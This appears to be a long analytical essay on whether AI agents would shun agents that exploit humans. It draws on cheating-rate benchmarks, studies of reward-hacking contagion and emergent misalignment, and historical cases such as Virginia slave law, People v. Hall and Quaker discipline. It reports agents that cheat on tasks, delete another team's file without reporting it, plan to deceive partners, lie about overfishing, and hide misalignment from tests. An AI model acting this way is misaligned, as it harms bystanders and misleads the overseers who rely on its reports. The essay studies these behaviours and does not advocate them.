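People can learn about a model's conduct from independent tests without waiting for a victim to identify it. In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how often agents running various models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was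 still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with other rates from the same test, which come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
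| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so anyone who judged an agent by its developer alone could be badly wrong. The specific model is a better guide, at least in this test. InternetUA describes the tracker as a way for businesses to assess the risk of deploying particular models, which gives them a reason not to use a model that cheats.

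Public scores give each developer a reason to improve its own models. But the more precisely people can assign blame, the less reason developers have to police one another. A developer with a good score may even gain customers when a rival is disgraced.

The cheating rate is also only a rough measure of how agents treat people. Deleting another team's file harms someone who never agreed to it, but an agent can also cheat by fooling an automated scorer, which takes nothing from a bystander. Gray Swan tests separately for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, and recorded a rate of 30.7% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A business choosing an agent to bring in customers might look at the cheating rate and ignore the dark pattern rate.

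Developers have occasionally withheld a model themselves. In September, OpenAI confirmed that, for safety reasons, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October and was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Also in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the model's successors, with a section on deception. One of those successors had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

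The decision resembles a commune disciplining a merchant before the creditors arrive. OpenAI gave up the early income from a new model. But concern for outsiders' opinion is only one possible motive, since a model that deceives its users is also a worse product and a legal risk. More importantly, people made the decision, so it is evidence that a developer may police its models, but only weak evidence about whether agents would police one another.

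The best direct evidence on AI agents is discouraging. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

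In-group policing requires members to avoid a member whose offence is exposed, but many of these agents copied the offence instead. The comparison is inexact because the agents were getting past an automated check rather than robbing a customer, and Vaid measured whether they copied a cheat rather than whether they would punish it. The lower figure after a rejection also suggests that a reviewer's verdict can matter, though Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection.

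### When people have less to withhold

All these incentives depend on W, which would shrink if agents came to trade mainly with one another. In the earlier example, with i at 0.5 and P at 5, policing is worthwhile as long as W is above 10. A fall in W from 100 to 20 would not change the group's decision, but a further fall to 8 would reverse it. People might therefore see little change in how agents treated them until they had lost most of their leverage.

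Cleaner fish show a mild version of this. They tend to serve clients that can visit several cleaning stations before resident clients, which can reach only one. A large resident can at least chase a cleaner that bites it.

One reply is that people can do much more than stop doing business with agents, since they also control the computers and make the laws. A government could suspend a developer's licence even if the developer's agents no longer had any human customers. This is a good reply as long as people keep that control, but a threat also has to be believable. London could seize a few bales of cloth without doing itself much damage. If some agents cheated a few thousand people, a country that relied on agents to run its hospitals and deliver its food could not easily switch them all off. A threat to suspend one model would be far more believable, provided that others could take over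 its work and that people could show which model was at fault.

Leverage might also pass from one agent to another. An agent that sells only to other agents could still lose business for cheating humans if some of its customers sell to people. If people refuse to buy from anyone who uses such a supplier, the agents that serve them will drop it. If those agents provide 30% of its income, that 30% is at risk. But the effect weakens along the chain. A firm that gets 30% of its income from that supplier has only 9% of its income indirectly at stake, and people would have to trace an offence through several companies to threaten even that.

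The most hopeful reply is that law could protect people from agents, as it protected some merchants when community responsibility declined. By then, rulers in some places had begun to enforce debts against the individuals who owed them. People could likewise use the leverage they have now to establish legal liability, inspection and compensation, which would not depend on agents' opinion of one another. However, the English statutes worked because the Crown could compel merchants from every town in the kingdom. Courts that protected people from agents would need similar power over the agents or their operators, and would have to keep it after people stopped being important customers.

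## Treatment of outsiders as evidence of character

Even if agents didn't care about humans and humans had nothing to withhold from them, agents might avoid a partner that exploits humans because they suspect it will cheat them next. Harrell and Traeger's participants may have had a similar suspicion about people who refused to help a bot.

### Kant on cruelty to animals

Immanuel Kant made an early form of this argument about animals. He thought that people owe animals nothing directly, because animals are not persons. But according to students' notes from his lectures, he also taught that cruelty to animals hardens someone towards people, and that we can judge a person's heart by how they treat animals. William Hogarth had told a similar story in his 1751 print series, *The Four Stages of Cruelty*. Its main character, Tom Nero, starts by tormenting animals and ends up a murderer, according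 to DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*.

The lecture notes include the claims that cruelty changes people for the worse and that it reveals what they are already like. The reputation argument depends only on the second claim, because an agent's treatment of humans could reveal its character even if that character never changed.

Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) gives a different reason for kindness. Cruelty dulls a person's sympathy, which is useful to morality, so cruel people fail in a duty to themselves even if they never harm another person. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, points out that this version avoids the common complaint that Kant relied on fragile claims about human psychology. The complaint does apply to the lectures and to the reputation argument. If cheating humans doesn't predict cheating agents, the reputation argument gives agents no reason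 to mind when humans are cheated.

Indirect protection also has gaps. Kant allowed people to slaughter animals painlessly, to work them within their strength, and to perform painful experiments on them for a good purpose if there was no alternative. Camenzind objects that Kant never weighs the animal's own interests, so no amount of suffering can outweigh the benefit to people. Agents that judged one another's character in this way would object to how an agent treated humans only if it made the agent look untrustworthy.

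### The argument and a worked example

Applied to AI agents, the argument has four steps.

1. Agents want partners that will deal honestly with them.
2. An agent may treat a powerful partner well only because it fears the consequences. How it treats those who cannot retaliate shows what it does without that fear.
3. An agent that exploits humans when it can get away with it is more likely than others to exploit agents when it can get away with it.
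4. Agents that learn of such exploitation will therefore trust the offender less and take their business elsewhere, whether or not they care about humans.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference one case should make. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents deal reliably with other agents and 100 do not, and that 10% of the reliable agents and 50% of the unreliable ones exploit a human when given the opportunity. Then 90 reliable agents and 50 unreliable ones exploit a human. If an observer knows only that an agent has done so, the probability that it is reliable falls from 90% to about 64% (90 in 140). If the agent held back instead, the probability rises slightly, to about 94%, because 810 of the 860 agents that held back are reliable.

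Whether the offender loses business after a fall to 64% depends on how much its partners could lose. Suppose an observer gains 1 from a deal if the partner is reliable and loses 3 if it isn't. The deal is then worth making only if the chance that the partner is reliable is above 75%. The observer can expect to gain 0.6 with an average partner but lose about 0.43 with a known exploiter of humans. If the observer would lose only 1 by being cheated, the threshold would be 50%, and it would still deal with the exploiter unless a partner with a better record offered similar terms.

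So the weight w in the deterrence condition can be above zero even among agents that have no concern for people. However, this depends on reliable agents seldom exploiting humans, and they may hold back only because they expect other agents to think badly of them otherwise. The table shows how the estimate changes with their conduct.

| Reliable agents that exploit a human | Unreliable agents that exploit a human | Chance that an observed exploiter is reliable |
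|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 64% |
| 25% | 50% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 98% |

In the fourth row, agents accept the exploitation of humans, so reliable agents do it as often as unreliable ones. Learning that an agent has cheated a human then leaves an observer's estimate at 90%. The signal therefore depends on the norm it is meant to support. The last row is worse for humans, because exploitation would improve an agent's reputation if good business agents were expected to exploit human customers and only incompetent ones failed to do so.

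The norm could also break down. With the 75% threshold, a single case of exploiting a human no longer deters partners once more than a sixth of reliable agents do it. The penalty then disappears, and the remaining reliable agents have less reason to refrain from exploiting humans.

Something other than reputation must therefore first make reliable agents treat humans better. Training could do this if the developers who took the most care to make their agents honest with people also produced the agents that were most honest with one another. The character argument could then explain why agents kept penalising exploitation after they took over most of the judging, but not how agents without such training would start penalising it.

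Unreliable agents might also weaken the signal by learning to behave well when watched. If observers caught only 10% of them exploiting a human, the same proportion as of reliable agents, catching an agent doing so would again not help observers judge its reliability. People would be safer only in dealings that others could see.

### How people judge those who harm or help outsiders

Experiments with people support the idea that an act can reveal much about character even when observers don't value the victim very highly. In one experiment from *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011), 68 students compared two men who had each discovered that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One man beat her up and the other beat up her cat. The students thought that beating the woman was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character.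 They also thought beating a cat was less common, but this did not explain the difference.

In a second study, 273 adults each read about only one of the men and judged either the act or the person. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the attack on the woman 80 for wrongness and the attack on the cat 73. For bad character, they gave the man who beat the woman 51 and the man who beat the cat 61.

By the same logic, exploiting a human could damage an agent's reputation more than exploiting another agent, even among agents that cared less about humans. But the questions about character were about cruelty and a lack of normal human feelings, and someone who defrauds customers for profit may not be cruel or violent. Participants in these two studies also didn't have to decide whether to do business with either man.

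Kindness to outsiders can make a bad impression when someone closer also needs help. In *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018), Everett, Faber and colleagues had 192 people read about a woman who could help either a relative or a larger number of strangers. In one version, she could spend the weekend with her lonely mother or rebuild houses for families who had lost theirs in a flood. Participants rated her from 1 to 7.

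| Rating | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Suitable as a friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Suitable as a boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Suitable as a political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

In a second study, each of 953 participants could send up to 30 cents to a partner, who would receive double and could return some of it. Participants sent an average of 18.5 cents to partners who favoured helping a relative and 18.6 to those who favoured helping strangers. They sent 17.2 cents to partners who approved of killing one innocent person to save several others and 20.1 to those who disapproved, although only one of the two stories used produced this difference. At least between strangers, there therefore seems to be more evidence that people distrust those who approve of harming an innocent person than that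 they distrust those who help even-handedly.

How much people trust someone who helps a stranger depends on whether a relative also needed help and on the helper's role. In *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020), participants judged a man who helped someone move furniture. When only one person needed help, they trusted him slightly more if that person was a stranger than if it was a cousin. When a stranger and a cousin both needed help, they trusted him less if he chose the stranger (4.81 out of 7) than if he chose the cousin (5.37). This result reversed for roles that demand impartiality, such as a professor who has time to advise either an unknown student or a cousin's daughter.

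Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2022) likewise found in *Biased Benevolence* that observers judge people less favourably for helping socially distant people at the expense of closer ones. They warn that efforts to make helping less biased could harm relationships and cooperation. But observers may be wrong about such helpers. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues found in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* that the people closest to real impartial altruists did not report worse relationships. Those people were also similarly altruistic, which may be why they didn't mind.

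An agent's nearest equivalent of a relative is probably its client. The restaurant owner in the earlier example might think an agent disloyal if it refused to post false reviews of the café. Another agent deciding whether to trade with it has more reason to welcome the refusal, since an agent that will cheat anybody for a client might cheat its trading partners too. An agent that arbitrates disputes or runs a marketplace has a role like the professor's, and could look untrustworthy if it favoured other agents over humans.

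The comparison with family can also mislead, because all these helpers did some good. An agent that has time to serve only one party may keep a good reputation if it chooses another agent over a human, but that does not mean observers would forgive it for stealing from the human.

### Whether bad conduct spreads in AI systems

Research on emergent misalignment offers some support for the third step of the argument, which is a factual claim about AI. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a relatively small set of examples) to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the examples contained nothing of the kind.

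*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code did not misbehave in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that was clearly meant for teaching. Betley's models seem to have learned something more general than a habit of writing bad code, much as Tannenbaum's students drew a general conclusion about the man who beat the cat.

Later researchers reproduced the effect with bad advice in various fields, including car maintenance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on such advice, but not after training on good advice in the same fields. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes misalignment that arises without retraining, from harmful examples in a model's prompt. The effect was much stronger when the examples appeared as answers for the model to continue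 than when the same text appeared as evidence about somebody else. An agent whose memory included its own frauds against customers might therefore be a greater risk to its partners than one that had only read about fraud.

The spread has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how similar test questions were to the training examples in the original model's internal representations, and found weaker misalignment on less similar questions in all twelve settings tested. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. A habit of cheating humans may therefore spread more to dealings with agents if the model represents the two situations as similar. For example, the model might represent two refund requests in English as similar even if one came from a human customer and the other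 from an agent. It might represent a chat with a pensioner and an automated exchange of price data as less similar.

*Conditional misalignment* gives further reason for doubt. It tested remedies such as mixing harmless examples into the training data or adding a round of harmless training afterwards. The treated models could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the original training. Similarly, an agent that had learned to cheat humans might do so only when a conversation looked like one with a human customer, and deal honestly with everyone else.

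A record of bad conduct can also go out of date quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless training examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Observers might not be able to tell from outside whether the misalignment was gone or only hidden, a possibility raised in *Conditional misalignment*. If they went on avoiding the agent, they would be right to do so if the misalignment was hidden, but otherwise they would be penalising the agent for a character it no longer had.

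Good conduct may spread too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested something close to Kant's claim. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents that favoured animal welfare and never mentioned humans. It gave more compassionate answers about both animals and humans than a similar model trained on documents about urban density. The difference in answers about humans persisted after further training on ordinary instructions.

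That is modest evidence for the argument. The test of compassion towards humans had only 15 questions and measured what the model wrote rather than how it treated anyone. The training in compassion for animals also made no significant difference to tests of power-seeking or willingness to accept correction, so its benefits did not extend to every good trait. A follow-up, *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), found that the benefit for moral reasoning about humans appeared only in English, the language of the training documents, whereas the effect on compassion for animals appeared in every language tested.

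### From beliefs about humans to cheating other agents

No published experiment appears to have trained agents to exploit humans and then measured whether they cheat other agents. In the nearest test, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum posts about how people use AI assistants. One copy was trained on documents saying that users mostly want to exploit others, and another on documents saying that users mostly want to help others. Both sets used the same tasks and settings.

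The researchers then gave five agents a simulated lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubled every month up to that limit, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Five agents running the original model sustained the stock for all 12 months. When the researchers replaced one of them with an agent running the copy that had read about exploitative users, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and the average group lasted 3.7 months. When the replacement had read about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

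The agent that had read about exploiters took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. In every run, it privately planned to mislead the others during that month. When it promised to keep to a limit, it broke the promise 82% of the time. In one run, it planned to take 12 tons when the limit was 10 because it could pass off the excess as an oversight, and then told the others that the excess had been a mistake.

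Changing what a model had read about humans led it to cheat other agents, which gives some support to the idea that attitudes spread. But the model had learned to expect exploitation from people, not to exploit them. The agents in the fishery also had human names such as Luke, so the model may have treated its victims as people. A control model trained on texts about misbehaving AI did less damage, and 5 of the 15 groups that included one such agent survived.

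In the same study, the model that had read about exploiters distinguished sharply between the parties it dealt with, and it mainly distrusted the kind of people it had read about. In a trust game, it had $10 and could send some to another player, who received triple the amount and might return part of it. After seeing ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned little, it sent a person 8 cents on average, but it sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided what to return. After seeing ten generous exchanges, it sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to a user of AI assistants.

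### Agents that cheat only humans

Agents could be consistently honest with one another and consistently dishonest with humans. Once enough of them behaved this way, observers would have no reason to think that an agent that exploited a human would also exploit other agents. Even if an agent's treatment of humans still somewhat predicted its treatment of other agents, a direct record of how it treats other agents would be better evidence and could make its treatment of humans nearly irrelevant.

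Suppose reliable agents cheat other agents in 1% of dealings and unreliable ones in 10%. After 50 honest dealings, an agent that started with a 90% chance of being reliable has a 99.9% chance. If observers learn that it exploited a human, the chance falls only to 99.5%, using the original rates of 10% for reliable agents and 50% for unreliable ones. For an agent with no record, the same news would lower the chance from 90% to 64%. The character argument therefore offers people the most protection from newcomers and the least from established agents, which may handle most of the trade.

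One reply is that 50 honest dealings prove little if the agent knew that others were watching and could retaliate. A seller may behave perfectly for years and then disappear with one very large payment. How the seller treated people who could not retaliate would be better evidence of what it would do when offered such a payment. The reply is strong where the stakes vary a great deal, but it depends on the assumption that the agent treats other agents well out of fear, rather than from a settled habit of treating agents well and humans badly.

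Another reply is that some agents are weak too. An agent that runs a cheap model, or that expects better ones to overtake it, might judge from a partner's treatment of humans how that partner will eventually treat it. There is little sign so far that weaker agents are in danger of being exploited by stronger ones. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which studied businesses run by competing models, found no evidence that more capable models were more likely to exploit weaker ones.

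It did find that conduct depended on circumstances. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the agents' emails as misaligned, although nobody had tried to provoke misconduct. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. Running low on stock multiplied the odds by 1.58. If pressures like these explain much of the bad conduct between agents, an agent that cheated a human when it was short of stock may be a safe partner when it is well stocked. Observers would then be wrong to blame the offence on character, and agents that learned from experience might stop doing so.

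### Inspection and contracts

Agents may also have less need than people to guess at one another's character. A person can't examine a plumber's intentions, but an agent might be able to check which model a partner runs, read its logs or put it through a thousand test deals before signing anything. If the tests showed that the partner cheated only humans, the agent could go ahead with less worry, and humans would lose the protection that the agent's uncertainty had given them.

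Contracts can achieve much the same without any inspection. In the earlier example, the observer loses 3 if a partner is dishonest, so it requires a 75% chance that the partner is reliable. If a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, the possible loss falls to 0.2 and the observer requires only a 17% chance. It would then accept the agent that exploited a human, which has a 64% chance of being reliable.

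These methods also have weaknesses. *Conditional misalignment* found that tests can miss misconduct that appears only in particular circumstances. Operators may refuse to open their logs, and a provider can change the model after the inspection. A contract works well for a printer paper delivery but less well for security advice or a negotiation, where the client may not discover for months that the agent deliberately did a poor job. Agents hiring for such work would still have reason to ask how a candidate had treated people who couldn't check up on it. Someone cheated over an ordinary purchase would benefit from such questions only if the agent responsible also wanted work that is hard to check.

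## When societies narrowed and widened whose treatment counted

Where respectable people routinely exploit outsiders, doing so is no sign of bad character. Many societies have been like this, and some later changed. Laws, court rulings and minutes show these changes better than private opinions do, because they are dated written records. They are imperfect evidence about reputation, since someone can escape punishment and still lose their neighbours' respect. But they record who could report a wrong, who judged it and what the wrongdoer could lose. The protection a reputation system offers depends on the same things.

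### Virginia, 1669 and 1705

In the 1660s, Virginia punished disobedient servants by making them serve longer. Longer service was no threat to people already enslaved for life, so their masters relied on violence. In *An act about the casual killing of slaves* ("casual" meant accidental), dated 20 October 1669, the Virginia General Assembly declared that a master committed no felony if he punished a resisting slave so severely that the slave died. The assembly reasoned that only planned malice made a killing murder, and that nobody could be presumed to plan to "destroy his owne estate" (reprinted in *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws*).

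The assembly treated the owner's self-interest as enough protection for the slave. The argument has some force, because a planter who killed a slave did lose valuable property. But a master in a rage doesn't weigh that loss, and one who expects a single death to frighten twenty other people into obedience may think it worthwhile. The operator of an AI agent could similarly assure people that no sensible business would ruin its own customers.

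The assembly's *An act concerning Servants and Slaves* (1705) let servants, but not slaves, complain to a justice of the peace, who could send the master to court. The court could order better food or lodging and, after a second justified complaint, sell the servant to somebody else. A master who whipped a white Christian servant naked without a justice's order owed the servant 40 shillings. If a slave resisted punishment and was killed, the killer went free "as if such incident had never happened".

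In the deterrence condition, the weight w that the law gave to such a death was zero, so more witnesses would not have added any deterrence. When a killing did have legal consequences, they were based on the owner's loss. If anyone killed a runaway under the procedure in the act, a county court valued the dead person in money and the public paid the owner. AI agents might similarly count a fraud against a human only as damage to the agent that represented the human.

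The rules of evidence were just as unequal. If a Black or Indian person, slave or free, raised a hand against a white Christian, the Christian's own oath was enough to prove it, and the penalty was thirty lashes. The assembly also had the act read aloud at every church door twice a year, so most people would have known whose injuries counted. Slavery in Virginia lasted another 160 years, until the Union won the Civil War.

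### Witnesses whom a court refused to hear

In gold-rush California, killing a Chinese man was murder, but the state's highest court made the crime very hard to prove. George Hall, a white man, killed a Chinese miner named Ling Sing, and three Chinese men testified at the trial, according to San Francisco State University's *Ling Sing*. The jury convicted Hall, but in *People v. Hall* (1854) the California Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it depended on Chinese testimony.

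The statute barred any "Black or Mulatto person, or Indian" from giving evidence for or against a white man. It did not mention Chinese people, but Chief Justice Murray gave two reasons for including them. Columbus had called the people he met Indians because he believed he was near Asia, and Murray concluded that the word had covered Asians ever since. Murray also held that, even if this was wrong, "black" must mean everyone who was not white.

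Murray also gave policy reasons for barring Chinese people from testifying. He claimed that their dishonesty was "proverbial", so their reports could not be trusted. But he worried more that letting them testify "would admit them to all the equal rights of citizenship", and that Californians might soon see them voting, sitting on juries and making laws.

The ruling did not change w, but it reduced q, the chance that an acceptable report gets through. If the court won't hear four out of five usable witnesses, the q of 0.3 in the earlier example falls to 0.06, and the offender's average loss falls from 6 to 1.2. That is less than the gain of 2, so the offender now gains on average, although the penalty is unchanged. White witnesses could still testify, so a Chinese miner's safety depended on who else was nearby. The bar on Chinese testimony could also hurt white people, because a white defendant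 could not call a Chinese witness to confirm an alibi.

The restrictions on Chinese testimony lasted into the 1870s. In *People v. Harrington* (1872), a trial judge refused to hear a Chinese witness against a white man accused of manslaughter. The man was acquitted, and the state's appeal failed. According to San Francisco State University's account, a state law of 1873 ended the restrictions.

AI agents could produce the same effect without Murray's hostility. If people's complaints were less accurate on average than machine logs, agents might filter out all human complaints to avoid weighing each one. A dishonest agent would then know to pick victims whose only witnesses were human.

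### A rule for wars between members

Many nineteenth-century lawyers gave full standing in international law only to states they considered civilised. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates openly argued about whether a rule of war should protect anyone else. They were discussing the dum-dum, a British bullet made near Calcutta. Its hard jacket left a little of the soft core exposed, so the bullet spread when it hit a body.

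Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, wanted to keep such bullets for use against "savage" enemies. He said that a civilized soldier who has been shot goes off to find an ambulance, while a savage shot two or three times keeps coming and cuts off your head. According to Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences*, Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, replied that "both the savage and the civilized enemy are men" and deserve the same treatment. The Belgian chairman also opposed distinguishing between enemies. In the final vote, 22 delegations voted for a ban, Britain and the United States voted against it, and Portugal abstained.

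Almost everybody had rejected Ardagh's double standard, at least in words. But the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily*, dated 29 July 1899, bound the powers that signed it only in wars with one another. Holls's *The Peace Conference at The Hague* describes a private meeting on 8 July at which the Dutch delegate van Karnebeek offered the British this limit as a reason to sign, pointing out that a ban on these terms would not apply to the "savage warfare" in which Britain was often engaged.

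The British still refused. They said they agreed with the principle but could not accept a text condemning bullets that their experts thought caused no unnecessary suffering. The declaration set no penalty, so the main risk to Britain was probably to its reputation among other governments. Its delegates cared enough about that to argue over the wording for weeks. Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

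China, Japan, Persia, Siam and Turkey all sent delegates, so the line between members and outsiders did not simply follow race or religion. The people Britain was fighting in India and the Sudan had no delegates, and their injuries came up chiefly as evidence of how well various bullets worked. Ardagh complained that after the battle of Omdurman, most of the wounded Sudanese who escaped had been hit by small British bullets, which had failed to stop them. The British public couldn't easily follow the argument either. Hansard records that when the MP John Dillon asked in the Commons whether the British delegate had opposed the ban, the government answered that the proceedings were secret.

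William Crozier, an American delegate, objected instead that the text banned bullets by how they were made, so a designer could obey it and still produce a crueller bullet, such as one that turned end over end inside the body. Crozier proposed banning any bullet more damaging than necessary to put a soldier out of action, but the majority found this too vague. A code of conduct for AI agents would face the same choice between a list of forbidden acts, which is easy to check but easy to evade, and a general ban on exploitation, which observers would interpret in different ways.

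### How the Philadelphia Quakers raised the price of slaveholding

The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which governed Quakers in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and some neighbouring areas, is the closest of these cases to a reputation norm. It could not fine or jail anyone, but it could lower a member's standing, and over about eighty years it came to do so for harming people who were mostly not Quakers. The Meeting's own account, *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* (1843), quotes its minutes at length and was written partly to encourage other slaveholders to follow the Quakers' example.

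| Year | What the meeting decided | What a member risked |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | It declined to judge a paper from German Quakers on whether slavery was lawful | Nothing |
| 1696 | Members should not encourage the import of slaves | Nothing specified |
| 1715 | Members should not import slaves, nor criticise one another for keeping them | A private warning, for importers |
| 1730 | Members should be very cautious about buying imported slaves | A private warning |
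| 1758 | Members should stop trading in slaves and free those they had | Traders lost their seat in business meetings and any office, and the meeting refused their donations |
| 1774 | Members should not give slaves away either | Expulsion for trading in slaves or giving them away without making amends; loss of office for refusing to free them |
| 1776 | Members must sign papers freeing their slaves | Expulsion |

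In the entry for 1715, the meeting asked members not to judge one another for keeping slaves, even in private, which went further than failing to count it as a wrong.

The Quakers' 1758 rule penalized members who kept buying and selling slaves. Those who only kept slaves received visits from the preacher John Woolman and others, who urged them to free them. The meetings apparently expelled few people for buying slaves. Most gave up the trade under the lighter penalties and repeated persuasion, and by 1774 the Quakers considered their members clear of it. Historians often describe the Quakers as moving from discouraging slaveholding in 1758 to expelling slaveholders in 1776, which is roughly right but leaves out the 1758 penalties for trading.

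Quakers enforced these rules on one another without depending on complaints from the enslaved. From 1743, local meetings had to answer a written question every year about whether their members were encouraging the import of slaves or buying imported slaves. In 1755 the yearly meeting told overseers to report offenders promptly. Other Quakers judged the offenders, and in the early years many of these judges owned slaves themselves.

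The meeting also had to keep closing loopholes. The 1758 rule covered members who avoided the word "slave" by buying someone for a very long term of years. Members could still give a slave to a relative without censure until 1774. That year the meeting also warned them against hiring other people's slaves and acting as executors of estates that included slaves.

A group that looked only to its own interests would not have done this. Enslaved people could withhold almost nothing from the Quakers as a body, and freeing them cost members a lot of money. But the Quakers believed that God had taken the slaves' side and could punish slaveholders. Their 1754 letter to members warned that slaveholding "draws down the displeasure of heaven", and the 1758 minute described the war then being fought on the frontier as a judgment. The letter also made an argument much like Kant's, that keeping slaves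 hardens the heart.

Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* explains that the war also led Quakers to examine their own conduct, after they gave up control of Pennsylvania's government when fighting broke out in 1756. Earlier efforts by a stubborn minority helped too. Quakers from Chester, near Philadelphia, had raised the issue of importing or buying slaves in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729, usually with disappointing results.

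The discipline applied only to Quakers. As early as 1712, the meeting regretted that traders outside its religious authority were bringing in more slaves. An AI developer that held its own agents to a high standard would have the same problem if its competitors did not.

### Cattle before the magistrates

Parliament's 1822 act against the cruel treatment of cattle protected victims that could neither complain nor return a favour. It is often called Martin's Act after Richard Martin, the MP who promoted it. Anyone could swear before a magistrate that a person had wantonly and cruelly beaten or abused a horse, cow, sheep or similar animal. Convicted offenders had to pay a fine of between ten shillings and five pounds, and those who didn't pay could go to prison for up to three months. The act also applied to owners, so Parliament did not share the Virginian presumption that people look after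 their own property.

The animals couldn't report mistreatment, so the act depended on people willing to report it for them. Martin took offenders to court himself, and in 1824 he and other campaigners founded the society that became the RSPCA, which brought many more prosecutions.

The act required much less than the Quakers did. It prohibited wanton cruelty but still let farmers work animals hard and slaughter them. A protection that requires the powerful to give up so little may be the easiest for a powerless group to obtain. For humans among AI agents, the equivalent would be a norm against hurting people for no reason. That norm would do little to help the café's owner in the earlier example, because the agent posted the false reviews for a client's profit.

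### Reason and the expanding circle

The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky thought that benevolence at first embraces only the family, then spreads to a class, a nation, a group of nations, all humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer opened *The Expanding Circle* (1981) with this passage, as Gwern points out in *The Narrowing Circle*. Singer thinks benevolence expands because people have to justify their conduct to the rest of their group. "It suits me" won't persuade anyone else, so they learn to give reasons that apply to everybody. Once they do, they have no good reason to limit their concern to the group, because an impartial observer would see membership as just another fact about a person.

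The Quakers reasoned this way in their 1754 letter, which asked readers to imagine themselves in the slaves' place. But William Edmundson, an early Quaker minister, had asked American Quakers, probably in 1675, whether they would want Black people to enslave them. The argument was available for a century before the meeting expelled anyone for refusing to free a slave, so reason can explain the direction of the change but hardly its timing. Gwern makes the same complaint about theories of moral progress in general, noting that sudden jumps in progress don't seem to depend on how many philosophers are thinking about ethics.

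Consistent reasoning can also narrow whose treatment counts. Chief Justice Murray argued that it would be absurd to bar Black and Indian Californians from testifying, when they often understood their duties to society, and then to accept testimony from foreigners who did not. He removed the inconsistency by excluding the foreigners too. An AI agent that noticed it was judging the treatment of humans and agents by different standards might likewise apply the lower standard to both.

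The widening also did not follow Lecky's order. Parliament began protecting cattle in 1822 but did not vote to abolish slavery in Britain's colonies until 1833.

### Safety and threat

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that inclusive morality depends on safe conditions. They think people evolved to respond flexibly to outsiders. When outsiders seem likely to bring disease or violence, or to compete for scarce resources, people develop a morality that favours their own group. Their morality can include more people where life is secure and institutions make it safe to deal with strangers. Leaders can also make people favour their own group by persuading them of a threat that isn't real.

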